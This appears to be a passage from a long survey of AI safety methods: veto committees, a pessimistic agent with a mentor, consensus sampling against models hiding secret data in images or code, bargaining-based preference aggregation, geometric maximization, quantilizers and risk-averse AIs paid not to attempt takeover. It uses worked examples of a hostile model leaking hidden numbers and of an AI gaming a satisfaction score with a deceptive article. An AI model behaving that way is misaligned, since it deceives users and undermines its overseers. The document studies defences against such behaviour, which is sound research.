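When *p* is 1 percent, a group of two members approves 98 percent of proposed actions, a group of 100 approves 37 percent, and a group of 500 approves less than 1 percent. For the group of 500 to approve 37 percent, each member could object to only about one proposed action in 500.

Real members would not be independent. Someone in the thread replied that subagents for neighbouring moments become more alike as they become more numerous, so their objections would largely coincide. In the extreme case, 100 identical members together veto only 1 percent of proposals, but 99 of them add no protection. A large committee is useful only if its members catch different problems, but those differences also make it slow to approve anything. The commenter accepted the reply for the timing of a shutdown, where subagents are similar, but not for cakes and power plants.

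### Acting on the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a single agent that treats its theories of the world much like members of a committee that needs unanimous consent. Such a committee is only as bold as its most worried member. The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1. It spreads its belief over many world models, each of which predicts what will follow from any course of action, and updates these beliefs as evidence arrives.

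At each step the agent lists its world models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 percent. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here *V* is the expected reward from following policy π if world model ν is true, with later rewards discounted. *M*<sup>β</sup> is the set of world models the agent has kept.

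Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one theory of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each is, and estimates the reward the mentor would get. It defers if that estimate exceeds its worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

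Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result covers any event *E* that has never happened, as long as recognising the event takes no more computing resources than the agent's class of world models allows. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

the agent never causes *E* for the first time. If *E* ever does happen, the mentor's own action brings it about.

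The term *w*(μ<sub>E</sub>) is the probability the agent initially gives to a model that matches the true world until *E* happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until *E* happens, no evidence can count against this model relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the model, and the worst case for causing *E* is zero reward. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to specify *E*, so the guarantee covers disasters they never thought of.

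The required β can be very high. If the agent initially gives the gloomy model a probability of one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires a β of 99.999 percent, while a β of 95 percent guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the agent would give the true model a higher probability by the time it began choosing its own actions.

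The protection ends once an event has a precedent. If the mentor disables a safety device once, for whatever reason, the theorem no longer covers the agent doing the same. The theorem also applies equally to unprecedented disasters and unprecedented cures, so the agent would avoid causing either. It can still improve on its mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

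Nobody can run this agent in a realistic setting, because the calculations are intractable unless the class of world models is very simple. The performance results also apply only in the long run, and they don't limit how many times the agent will need help before then.

### Answers that several models could have given

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a guarantee for existing systems. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a vulnerability in ordinary-looking code, in ways that provably nobody can detect from the output alone. The method therefore compares how likely several models were to produce the output.

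The designer supplies *k* models, the number *s* of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. The designer does not need to specify which models are safe.

1. Pick a model at random and let it generate a candidate answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have generated exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
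4. If the answer fails, start again. After *R* failures, abstain.

Suppose three models, two of them assumed safe, assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08 to an answer. The two smallest average 0.02 and all three average 0.04, so the algorithm accepts the answer with probability 0.02/0.04, or half the time. If all three probabilities are equal, it always accepts the answer. If two are zero, it never does, however high the third is.

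Setting *s* to 1 turns this into a strict veto system, in which any model can block an answer by giving it zero probability. The safety guarantee still holds, but one hostile model can force the system to abstain every time. Raising *s* to *k* removes the vetoes, and the system outputs the answer of a randomly chosen model.

For any set *U* of unsafe answers, the probability of producing one satisfies

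$$q(U)\le R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

where the sum runs over the *s* models least likely to produce an answer in *U*. If those models average one unsafe answer in a million and *R* is 10, the combined system produces at most one in 100,000. As with the pessimistic agent, nobody has to define what counts as unsafe.

How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap, meaning how much probability they place on the same answers. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9<sup>R</sup>. This limit is 35 percent after 10 rounds and takes 44 rounds to fall below 1 percent. By then, the bound on risk has risen to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

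Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from the open model Janus-Pro-7B. They used three sources, two of them ordinary and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the true leak rate could still be as high as 12 percent, though the theory predicts a rate close to zero for this attack.

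The researchers say the test was easy. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave all its probability to a single image that the others were very unlikely to produce. Separately trained language models may have almost no overlap on long answers, because there are so many ways to phrase the same thing. Overlap is much more likely for yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, so small leaks can add up over repeated calls. It offers little protection if the supposedly safe models share an error.

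*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains half as often. When every candidate has failed, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. But Kalai and colleagues prove that their own algorithm makes the best possible trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk, so the variant must have a weaker guarantee.

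### Choosing the default

The safety of each of these systems depends on its default, which is what it does when it cannot find an acceptable action. Declining to draw a picture is harmless, but it is dangerous for an autopilot to stop steering. Even a default that is safe before a task begins may be dangerous halfway through, for example when an AI has moved half of a hospital's patient records to a new system. Wentworth and Lorell ask only that the default be tolerable by the designers' standards, and suggest doing nothing. An AI that acts in the world over a long period would probably need a different default for each stage of its work.

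Handing control to a person avoids some of this trouble, because a person can react to the situation. But somebody competent must be available at every moment, which is unrealistic for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. That person can also make mistakes, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not rule out a disaster caused by the mentor.

The default also has to be acceptable as a frequent outcome. In a strict veto system, a hostile or faulty member can trigger it at will, so anyone who benefits from the default has a reason to corrupt one member. Requiring more objections to block an action makes the default harder to trigger this way, but it lets through actions that a lone honest member would have stopped.

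Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the prevented failures are. Suppose a single model produces one unsafe answer in a million, and a consensus system eliminates those but abstains on 10 percent of requests. It withholds 100,000 answers for each unsafe one it prevents. That would be too many for a tool that illustrates birthday cards, but it could be justified for a system that writes the control software of a power grid.

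## Combining several people's interests or values by bargaining

A veto stops an AI from doing what one party cannot accept, but it doesn't determine which acceptable action the AI should take. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people who may want very different things and must learn what each of them wants. A single person can pose the same problem, for example by wanting both to finish a novel and to spend every evening with the children.

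Voting is not enough, because it ignores how much each person has at stake. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The first plan wins the vote four to one. To do better, the AI needs to know how strongly people prefer things and have a rule for combining those strengths.

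### The argument for adding

The main argument for a weighted sum is Harsanyi's theorem, with the AI in the place of the group. The AI and the people it serves must all obey the expected utility axioms. The AI must also rank one gamble at least as high as another if it is at least as good for everyone, a condition that goes by the name of ex-ante Pareto in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The AI's utility function then has to take the form

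$$U(x)=\sum_{i} w_i\,u_i(x)+b$$

where *u*<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s utility function, *w*<sub>i</sub> is that person's weight and *b* is a constant.

If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the AI must be indifferent too, so its utility can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. The axioms also require that an even mixture of two gambles have a utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and for the AI. The AI's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant.

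*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The essay warns against adding a separate term for equality to such an AI's utility function, because the AI could then make a choice that everybody opposes. Suppose the AI scores each outcome by adding two people's utilities and subtracting the gap between them. It can give each person a utility of 3 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both people prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each in expectation. The AI scores the certain option at 6 and either result of the toss at 0, so it chooses the certain option against both people's preferences.

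Nash bargaining avoids this mistake because it multiplies expected utilities, so the toss scores 5 × 5 = 25 and the sure option scores 3 × 3 = 9. However, it violates the independence axiom. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that nearly meets the Pareto condition must also nearly maximize a weighted sum of utilities, so relaxing that condition slightly would do little to avoid adding.

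The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem has little ethical significance, because it only represents preferences in a convenient form. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) that if a utilitarian ranking of riskless options already exists, anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted version of it. Neither the theorem nor this reply determines the weights, so an AI's designers would still have to choose them.

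### Dividing a cake

Ngo objects that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of two people's utilities can't be relied on to divide a cake between them. In the example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to their share, and they want to build one agent to act for both. If Alice gets a share *x* and her weight is *w*, the agent maximizes *wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*). It gives Alice the whole cake when *w* is above one half, and Bob the whole cake when *w* is below one half. At exactly one half, it is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to either of them.

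When two people divide a cake and one gets a share *x*, Nash bargaining maximizes *x*(1 − *x*), which peaks at one half, so each gets half the cake. A coin toss for the whole cake gives the same product, because each person then expects half. But the loser of the toss gets nothing from keeping the agreement, and so has an incentive to break it.

A commenter replied that Ngo had underestimated what people with linear utilities would accept. Suppose the ingredients make 1.2 cakes for one person or 1 cake for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who gets more cake from them. Splitting the ingredients gives each person an average of 0.55 cakes. Giving them all to whoever gets more cake from them gives each an average of 0.6, so both should agree in advance to an agent that adds their utilities. Nash bargaining in advance would lead to the same deal. Ngo accepted the point about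 ideal bargainers, but answered that such a deal rewards people for lying about how many ingredients they need, tempts whoever loses to defect, and lets outsiders divert cake by offering discounts on one person's behalf.

For a single decision, the two methods are closer than they appear in the cake example. In the earlier pie example, the Nash bargain gave the parties utilities of about 0.667 and 0.577. If we rescale each party's utility so that these numbers become 1, the same split has the largest sum, so a utilitarian can accept it. It is also best for whoever is worse off, since any other split pushes one party below 1, so an egalitarian can accept it too. Garrabrant proves that a scale with both properties exists whenever the parties can randomize and some option benefits everyone.

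The catch is that this scale depends on the available options, so the implied weights change from one decision to the next. Harsanyi's agent keeps the same weights throughout. Peitler and Schlag prove that no group preference satisfying the expected utility axioms can always pick the Nash bargain, and they propose a sum in its place:

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i \frac{v_i-d_i}{\alpha_i-d_i}$$

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is what party *i* gets, *d*<sub>i</sub> is what it gets without a deal, and α<sub>i</sub> is the most it could get from any deal that leaves nobody worse off. Doubling a party's utilities doubles both the top and the bottom of its fraction, so the rule needs no common unit. In the pie example it gives the risk-neutral party three quarters. But with the cake, the sum is *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 for every division, so the rule ranks all divisions equally, as the evenly weighted sum does. Peitler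 and Schlag also warn that a planner who is free to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

### Where each party's zero lies

Nash bargaining needs no common unit either, but it does need a zero for each party, set at its disagreement point (what it gets if there is no deal). The rule must discard any option that leaves someone worse off than no deal before multiplying the parties' gains. Otherwise, an option that left two parties worse off by 2 and 3 would score (−2) × (−3) = 6 and beat an option that gained each of them 2, which scores only 4.

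The rule also fails when one party cannot gain from any deal. That party's gain is zero under every option, so every product is zero, and the rule scores a plan that gives the other parties 5 each the same as one that gives them nothing. The natural fix is to leave that party out of the product but still forbid options that make it worse off. A party that can gain only a billionth of a unit, however, stays in the product and counts as much as anyone else.

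One political reason to set the zero point at what people would get without the AI is that those it would leave worse off may try to stop it. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagined one party that gets 1 if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 if 90 percent becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning, for an expected value of 0.3. An AI that made only paperclips would leave the staple party with 0, so that party would want to shut the project down. An even gamble between paperclips and staples gives each party an expected 0.5, so both can support it.

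Another commenter objected to protecting everyone's current position. A kidnapper who has enslaved somebody would be worse off if an AI freed the captive, so a rule against making anyone worse off would let the kidnapper block the rescue. Designers could choose a fairer starting point, such as one where nobody is enslaved, but they would then be making a moral judgment that bargaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

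With three or more parties, some of them may also be able to leave together. Suppose three people can share 12 units if they all agree and get nothing alone, but two of them could get 9 as a pair. An equal split gives each person 4, so the pair would do better to leave. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, keep individual disagreement points in the product but treat what coalitions could get as a constraint. In this example, maximizing the product of the three shares while giving the pair at least 9 in total gives each member of the pair 4.5 and the other person 3.

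### When the parties can lie

These calculations assume that the AI knows everybody's utilities, but it may have to ask people for them, and they can gain by lying. In the pie example, the risk-averse party gets a third of the pie. If that party claims to be risk-neutral, the AI splits the pie evenly, and the party gains an extra sixth. A party can also gain by overstating what it could get without a deal. Weighted sums have a similar problem, since people gain by exaggerating how much they care about whatever the AI is deciding.

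Gibbard's theorem limits what any method can do about this. If a procedure doesn't use chance and nobody can ever gain by acting strategically under it, then it either lets one person dictate the result or can reach only two outcomes. In a later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) avoid this limit by having people work before the robot does. The robot watches what they choose and then maximizes the sum of their payoffs. Suppose a woman earns 10 a day from the job she likes best and 6 from one she might pretend to like. Pretending for five days loses her 20 in earnings, so if misleading the robot would gain her only 15, she does better to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues show that people reveal their preferences truthfully when they earn a large enough share of the rewards by their own actions, a safeguard that would be lost if an AI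 did nearly all the work.

In March 2025, Ngo argued that parties who cannot trust one another's reports should bargain over decision procedures instead of outcomes. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by following it. Ngo's example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. A cutter who makes two pieces they value equally is sure to get half by their own standards, and the chooser is sure to get at least half by theirs.

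Even cut-and-choose does not always reward honesty. It guarantees each person a minimum, but a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can exploit them. For example, Alice may like chocolate and vanilla equally while Bob wants only chocolate. If Alice cuts a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla, she can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake.

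Ngo's other reason for bargaining over procedures is that nobody can list every future decision in advance. A rule such as "you decide about housing and I decide about holidays" covers cases that neither party foresaw. So do rules that let the parties take decisions at random, vote between two options, or choose one member to decide. Ngo compares four forms that a combined agent could take:

| What the parties agree on | Merits | Faults |
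|---|---|---|
| A complete policy covering every situation | No alternative is better for everyone | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| One expected utility maximizer | Obeys the standard axioms | Inflexible, with no method for building it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the parties can actually set it up | Open to strategic behaviour and hard to reason about |
| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, practical to set up, and stable when parties act strategically | Hard to design and to reason about |

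An agent of the last kind might have nothing that looks like beliefs or goals. Its members could have both, but the procedure only turns their inputs into decisions. Ngo hopes to restore beliefs and goals to the agent as a whole by using a separate mechanism for each part of its thinking.

The agent's beliefs would be the prices in prediction markets, where its subagents would buy and sell claims about what will happen. A subagent that spotted a mistaken price could profit by correcting it.

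Subagents would choose actions by auction, because a complicated plan needs control of many things at once. They would bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earned. A subagent that exaggerated its plan's value would have to pay more than the plan earned.

Markets cannot settle disagreements about values, because no later event shows which value was correct. Ngo therefore proposes voting by random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Suppose two subagents have equal votes, and each values its own favourite option at 10 and the other's at 0. If both vote for their favourites, each has an expected value of 5. If a compromise is worth 7 to both, they gain by switching to it together. But if only one switches, its expected value falls to 3.5 while the other's rises to 8.5, so they need an agreement that both will keep. Subagents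 could also adopt extreme positions to gain concessions in exchange for abandoning them.

Ngo conjectures that ideal bargainers would often settle on something like this combination, but describes the work as vague and tentative. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Parties with different beliefs might also bet some of their influence on those beliefs, which would shift power between them as events unfolded.

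### Bargains between groups

Coalitional agency is supposed to describe people, companies and countries alike. For Nash bargaining to work the same way at every scale, two groups that each bargain internally and then with each other would have to choose what all their members would have chosen by bargaining together, but in general they don't.

Suppose two societies, North and South, have two members each. A member's utility is zero if they live outside any society, and a society's score is the product of its members' utilities. The societies can adopt plan X or plan Y, or have no deal:

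| | North's members | South's members | North's score | South's score | All four bargain together | The societies bargain as units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 6 | 1 | – | – |
| Plan X | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 × 4 = 36 | (9 − 6)(4 − 1) = 9 |
| Plan Y | 4 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 × 2 = 32 | (16 − 6)(2 − 1) = 10 |

The four members bargaining together choose X, while the two societies choose Y. Multiplying out the societies' product shows why. If *N* and *S* are the scores under a plan, and *d*<sub>N</sub> and *d*<sub>S</sub> are the scores without a deal, then

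$$(N-d_N)(S-d_S)=NS-d_S N-d_N S+d_N d_S$$

The term *NS* is the product for the single large bargain, and the last term is the same for every plan. The two cross terms in the middle subtract 9 + 24 = 33 from plan X and 16 + 12 = 28 from plan Y, which is enough to reverse their order. Both cross terms are zero only if each society's score without a deal is zero, which would mean that at least one member of each society gained nothing from belonging to it. The societies still choose Y if their scores are geometric means instead of products.

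Joining a group can also reduce a person's share. Three people dividing a sum of money would normally get a third each. If two of them bargain as one party with the same standing as the third person, the third person gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Chae and Heidhues call this the joint-bargaining paradox and derive it from a version of Nash bargaining in which coalitions are the bargainers.

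One explanation is that people who merge give up separate rights to make proposals. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) tests a remedy in a three-player example that uses a different method of sharing gains. Two players with private information expect about 1.135 each if they bargain separately and 1.125 if they merge. When larger coalitions get proportionally more chances to propose, the figure for merging rises to 1.167. Counting members this way removes one penalty for joining a group, but it would not make North and South agree with their members, because their scores already count each member once.

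Logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric average of members' probabilities, has no disagreement points and handles nested groups more consistently. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves that replacing one member with several subagents leaves the group's probabilities unchanged if the subagents' pooled probabilities match the original member's and their weights add up to its weight.

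In the same model, an agent gains from joining a group if its favoured outcomes become likely enough to raise its average log-probability score. But an agent can gain while one of its own subagents loses, so an AI that satisfied a country's government might still fail the people in it. For some collections of agents, no set of positive weights lets them all gain, and two agents with different probabilities can never both gain when there are only two possible outcomes.

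### Who counts as a party

A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so adding people up in groups first need not change the result. With equal weights, plan Y beats plan X by 11 to 10 whether or not North and South add up their own members first. A fixed sum also doesn't depend on what anyone could get by refusing to cooperate, so it gives no advantage to people who can make threats. Its designers have to defend the weights directly, whereas the designers of a Nash bargain have to defend the disagreement point and the division of people into parties.

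Both methods need a list of whose interests count, and anyone who can change the list can gain. If Alice makes a copy of herself that also wants Alice's share of the cake to grow, the Nash product becomes *x*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *x*) and her share rises from a half to two thirds. Under a sum that gives each agent equal weight, Alice gets the whole cake. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences for this reason. If the AI served whoever exists at the time, people could gain by creating allies, eliminating opponents or changing what others want, and the AI might have the same incentives.

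Fixing the list at the people alive today prevents this, but leaves future people dependent on how much the living care about them. It also doesn't settle which kinds of agent belong on the list. Suppose 99.99 percent of all agents were machines that had no feelings and wanted only paperclips. A rule that counted every agent's preferences would lead to many paperclips, while a rule that counted only welfare would give the machines no weight. A bargain based on power would lead to many paperclips if the machines were free, but not if someone had confined them all.

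## Maximizing a geometric mean as a milder form of optimization

Nash bargaining scores a plan by multiplying the parties' gains, so a plan that gains one party nothing scores zero, however much the others gain. Some researchers hope that an AI could score its own decisions the same way, so that it would not stake everything on one bet, one hypothesis about the world or one value.

### A repeated bet

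Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave people $25 and half an hour to bet as much as they liked on each flip of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If every bet pays even money, a player who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything on heads each time. Expected wealth then grows by 20 percent a round and reaches 25 × 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about $155, after ten rounds. But all of that average comes from the 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 percent, chance that the coin lands heads ten times in a row, which leaves the player with $25,600, and in every other case the player ends up with nothing.

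A player who maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth instead picks the fraction *f* that maximizes

$$(1+f)^{0.6}(1-f)^{0.4}$$

Staking everything makes this zero. It peaks at *f* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the Kelly stake for this coin. For bets that pay *d* dollars per dollar staked, *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) gives the Kelly stake as *p* − *q*/*d*, where *p* is the chance of winning and *q* the chance of losing.

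| Fraction staked | Change in expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | +4% | +2.0% |
| 39% | +7.8% | about 0 |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | +20% | ruin at the first loss |

Over many rounds, the growth rate of a player's wealth almost certainly approaches the figure in the last column. Above a critical stake, about 39 percent for this coin, wealth eventually shrinks towards nothing even though each bet is favourable. A Kelly bettor avoids that but still loses two thirds of their money after five losses in a row. Many gamblers therefore bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. With this coin, betting half the Kelly stake gives about three quarters of the growth rate.

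### Sharing control among hypotheses

Garrabrant extends the idea from money to beliefs. The agent in this model knows what it wants, but is unsure how the world will respond to its actions. It has several hypotheses, and each implies a best action. Suppose there are three:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Best action | Reward for that action if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | 1 |
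| 2 | 39.9% | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | C | 1,000,000 |

If every other action earns nothing, the expected rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.399 for B and 1,000 for C. An agent that maximizes expected reward always chooses C because of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an absurdly large reward for it. A vote weighted by each hypothesis's probability would prevent the mugging, but A would win every time and hypothesis 2 would have no influence.

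Garrabrant's rule looks at the probability that the agent takes each hypothesis's best action, and maximizes the weighted geometric mean of those probabilities:

$$p_A^{0.6}\;p_B^{0.399}\;p_C^{0.001}$$

The maximum is at *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.6, *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.399 and *p*<sub>C</sub> = 0.001. Each hypothesis gets influence equal to its probability, and raising the reward for C from a million to a trillion does not change these values. This is Thompson sampling, an established method in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true.

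Thompson sampling also helps an agent learn. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain path. An agent that gives this hypothesis enough weight will always avoid the path, so it will never discover that there are no wolves. An agent that uses Thompson sampling still tries the path now and then. If it initially gave the true hypothesis some probability and gets good feedback on its goal, its chance of choosing the best action approaches certainty.

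Thompson sampling can be unsafe because it ignores how harmful an action would be under the hypotheses that don't favour it. If hypotheses 1 and 2 both predict that C would wreck a power station, the agent still chooses C one time in a thousand. Over 1,000 decisions, with no evidence to lower that rate, it would have a 63 percent chance of choosing C at least once. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead gives up some learning to avoid unprecedented disasters. Kelly betting avoids ruin because it maximizes the geometric mean of wealth, but Thompson sampling maximizes the geometric mean of the hypotheses' chances of determining the action, which gives no protection against ruin.

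### Where to average and where to multiply

Even Thompson sampling uses some ordinary averaging. Each hypothesis can leave an action's outcome uncertain, and the agent averages over the possible outcomes before it compares hypotheses. Nash bargaining similarly averages over what might happen to each person, then multiplies across people. In general, Garrabrant advises averaging within any group whose parts may be sacrificed for one another, and multiplying across groups.

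Where the boundaries go can decide the outcome. Suppose an AI is choosing a plan for two households:

| | Ann, Ben | Cal, Dee | Average of all four | Product of household averages | Product of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0, 40 | 0, 0 | **10** | 20 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0, 20 | 5, 5 | 7.5 | 10 × 5 = **50** | 0 |
| Plan 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 × 6 = 36 | **1,296** |

An AI that maximizes the average over everyone gives Ben everything. An AI that treats each household as a unit protects Cal and Dee but still sacrifices Ann for Ben. The AI chooses the even plan only if it multiplies across all four people.

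Very small groups are also a problem, because at the extreme the agent would just take actions in proportion to their utilities and would hardly be optimizing. Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on the context, and suggests keeping groups small while an agent is still exploring and learning, even if larger groups would be better eventually. Designers can use these terms to describe the choice of group size, but they still have no method for making it.

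### What a logarithm leaves unchanged

Maximizing a geometric mean is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of a score, which ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the score itself. The method therefore gives limited protection against a flawed score. Suppose an AI that writes articles gets a reader satisfaction score of 100 for an honest article and 1,000 for one that tricks readers into clicking five stars. The natural logarithms are 4.6 and 6.9, so the AI still publishes the deceptive article.

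The AI might still use the trick even if it could fail. If the trick works nine times in ten and otherwise scores 1, its geometric expectation is 1,000<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 500, still five times the score of the honest article. The AI would prefer honesty only if a failed trick scored less than one ten-millionth. Maximizing a geometric mean makes an AI avoid gambles that could leave it with almost nothing by its own measure, so it can't deter cheating when cheating is safe.

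Multiplying several scores instead of adding them can change how outcomes rank. Suppose an AI's work is scored on speed and accuracy, and it can get either 100 for speed and 1 for accuracy, or 30 for both. The first option has the larger sum, 101 to 60, but the second has the larger product, 900 to 100. Multiplying scores ranks outcomes the same way as adding their logarithms, so improving accuracy from 1 to 30 counts for far more than improving speed from 30 to 100. Developers can combine reward models this way in training.

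However, a product doesn't hold any score to a minimum above zero. If the AI could raise speed to 1,000, the lopsided option would win again, by 1,000 to 900. A product also doesn't protect anything the designers left out, whereas consensus sampling and the pessimistic agent can cover harms that nobody listed in advance. Suppose the balanced option scores 1 for user safety, while a third option scores (25, 25) for speed and accuracy and 30 for safety. If the AI multiplies only speed and accuracy, the balanced option wins by 900 to 625. With safety included, it loses by 900 to 18,750.

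### The position of zero

A geometric mean also depends on where the scale's zero is set. The agent in the first section preferred a sure 4 to an even gamble between 1 and 9. If its designers add 10 to every value, the sure option becomes 14 and the gamble yields 11 or 19, with a geometric expectation of about 14.5. The agent now prefers the gamble. An ordinary average would favour the gamble by 1 in both cases.

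The choice of zero can be disputed even for money. Many of Haghani and Dewey's players staked more than 20 percent, and some bet all the money they had in the game. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan 2016) shows that this can be rational for players who also count their wealth outside the game. Suppose a player has $100 at home and $25 in the game, with one flip left. The Kelly stake is 20 percent of $125, which is the entire $25. Likewise, an AI that managed a small part of a large fund and cared about the whole fund could gamble away its part.

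Negative values cause a more basic problem, because they have no real logarithm. Garrabrant recommends the method for natural quantities, such as money, that can't fall below zero. But an AI can also cause debts and injuries, and its designers would have to decide how to put these on a scale with no negative numbers. A single agent acting in a changing world may have nothing like a disagreement point to set the zero. Garrabrant lists the origin of the zero points among the approach's flaws and says the approach is not yet a complete framework.

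### Why people worried about AI resist the approach

Garrabrant suspects that humans evolved to reason geometrically, and that the community concerned with AI risk has argued itself out of doing so, partly because its members believe that the world may end soon or that a single event will settle its future. The usual case for Kelly betting depends on long-run growth, which matters little if only a few rounds remain. Garrabrant answers that there are good reasons to bet this way even once, and that people should be wary of abandoning a well-practised strategy in the last round.

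A geometric maximizer should also act almost like an ordinary maximizer when it controls only a tiny part of the total it cares about, because a logarithm is nearly a straight line over a small enough range. For example, a donor who cares about all the money available for a cause has little reason to be cautious with a small share of it. Garrabrant replies that the donor's real influence may be larger, because others who reason in the same way will make the same bet. This reply fails when the outcomes of these bets are largely independent, so it offers little reassurance about an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in a vast universe.

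A third influence is the Dutch book argument for having a utility function, which Garrabrant answers with the example of Alice and Bob.

The last is pessimism. People who expect to fail by default have reason to take long shots, since only luck can save them. Garrabrant draws the opposite conclusion, because if their view of the world is right, they will probably lose anyway, so their best hope is that it is wrong. In that case, their taking large risks would do the most harm.

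### Satisficers and quantilizers

Another way to limit optimization is to use a satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold. But nothing stops it from choosing a harmful plan that meets the threshold, and it might even build a maximizer as a convenient way to meet it.

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter alternative, the quantilizer. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the plans that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might produce. Suppose one in 1,000 of those plans gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An agent that maximizes the score, or its logarithm, always chooses that plan. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent chooses it one time in 100. More generally, drawing from the top fraction *q* makes any bad plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it would be if the trusted source chose.

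This handles flawed measures better than a geometric mean does, but it limits the AI to plans its trusted source might have come up with. The risk also accumulates, so a 1 percent chance of picking the harmful plan on each choice becomes a 63 percent chance of picking it at least once over 100 independent choices.

### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes risk aversion as a fallback in case an AI's goals turn out wrong. An AI that dislikes risk might accept a modest payment for cooperating and not gamble on taking over. The proposal recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

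$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where *w* is the AI's own wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. With α = 0.01, the AI would prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

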